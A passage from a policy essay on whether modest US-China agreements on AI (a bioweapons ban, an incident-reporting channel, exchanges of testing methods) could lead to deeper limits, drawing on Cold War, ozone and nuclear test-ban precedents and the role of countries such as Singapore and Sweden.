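Supporters of a gradual approach think the two governments should start where their interests clearly coincide. Neither wants terrorists to use AI against the financial system or to make a biological weapon, and neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways to verify it, then adding a global alert system. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon but that modest steps could lead to deeper ties.

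The Cold War offers some support. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Fear after the crisis produced both agreements, so the hotline probably didn't cause the treaty. But the two governments did move quickly from the first to the second.

Critics worry that small deals can replace large ones. A pact against terrorists restrains people both governments already want to stop, and leaves the governments free to race. It also lets leaders tell worried voters that they have dealt with the problem. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI's value in global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

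Some environmental treaties that began with modest commitments led to effective limits, and others did not. The Vienna Convention of 1985 only committed countries to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, but within about two and a half years they had added the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs. The climate convention of 1992 also began modestly, with broad aims and regular meetings, but three decades later the world's carbon dioxide emissions were more than 50% higher. The outcomes differed mostly because CFCs were cheaper to restrict and easier to replace than fossil fuels, not because of how the first agreements were worded. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels than CFCs in both respects.

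The worry that small agreements will displace a larger one is the weaker of the two arguments for now, because no larger agreement is under negotiation. The value of the small agreements depends on whether they produce something that a limit on AI would need. An exchange of testing methods could, since the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability before they could restrict it. The incident channel in its present form lets each side decide what to report, but it could also help if each side had to report a loss of control within a fixed time and answer questions about it.

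A channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China suspended several sets of talks in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan, and it could do the same with talks on AI. Detailed procedures and technical staff who know each other would make the channel depend a little less on political relations.

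The next chance to add such details is in December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be progress if they agreed on how to define a reportable incident, on a written text about military decisions, or on a date for exchanging test results. None of these steps would slow development, but if the year ended without any of them, that would suggest the talks are mainly for show.

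### What other countries can do

Other governments can't make the United States and China agree, but they can build support for an agreement. In 1958 Ireland began pressing the United Nations for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly unanimously supported the idea in 1961, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the following years. Ireland was a small country with no nuclear weapons to give up and no lead to protect, so neither superpower could easily accuse it of seeking an advantage.

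Singapore already plays a similar part in AI. In 2025 it brought together researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, who agreed on priorities for safety research. Countries like Singapore could host the technical talks that the United States and China find awkward to hold at home. They could also invite both to join a wider incident channel, since a rogue model would not stay within two countries. Developing countries will probably support an agreement only if it addresses Pakistan's complaint, for example by guaranteeing access to useful AI for countries that accept limits on dangerous AI.

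The UN's scientific panel could help by giving governments a risk assessment that neither an American company nor the Chinese state controls. American opposition limits the panel's authority in Washington, but Chinese officials may trust the panel more than they trust Amodei.

Other countries could also build verification equipment before anyone asks for it. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the Geneva disarmament conference set up a group of scientists to design a worldwide network of seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests. The group ran international trials for years while the superpowers kept testing weapons. When governments finally negotiated a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s, the design was largely ready. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. Britain, Japan or the Netherlands could likewise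 offer their data centres as test sites for the devices that inspectors would need to verify an AI agreement, without waiting for the United States or China.
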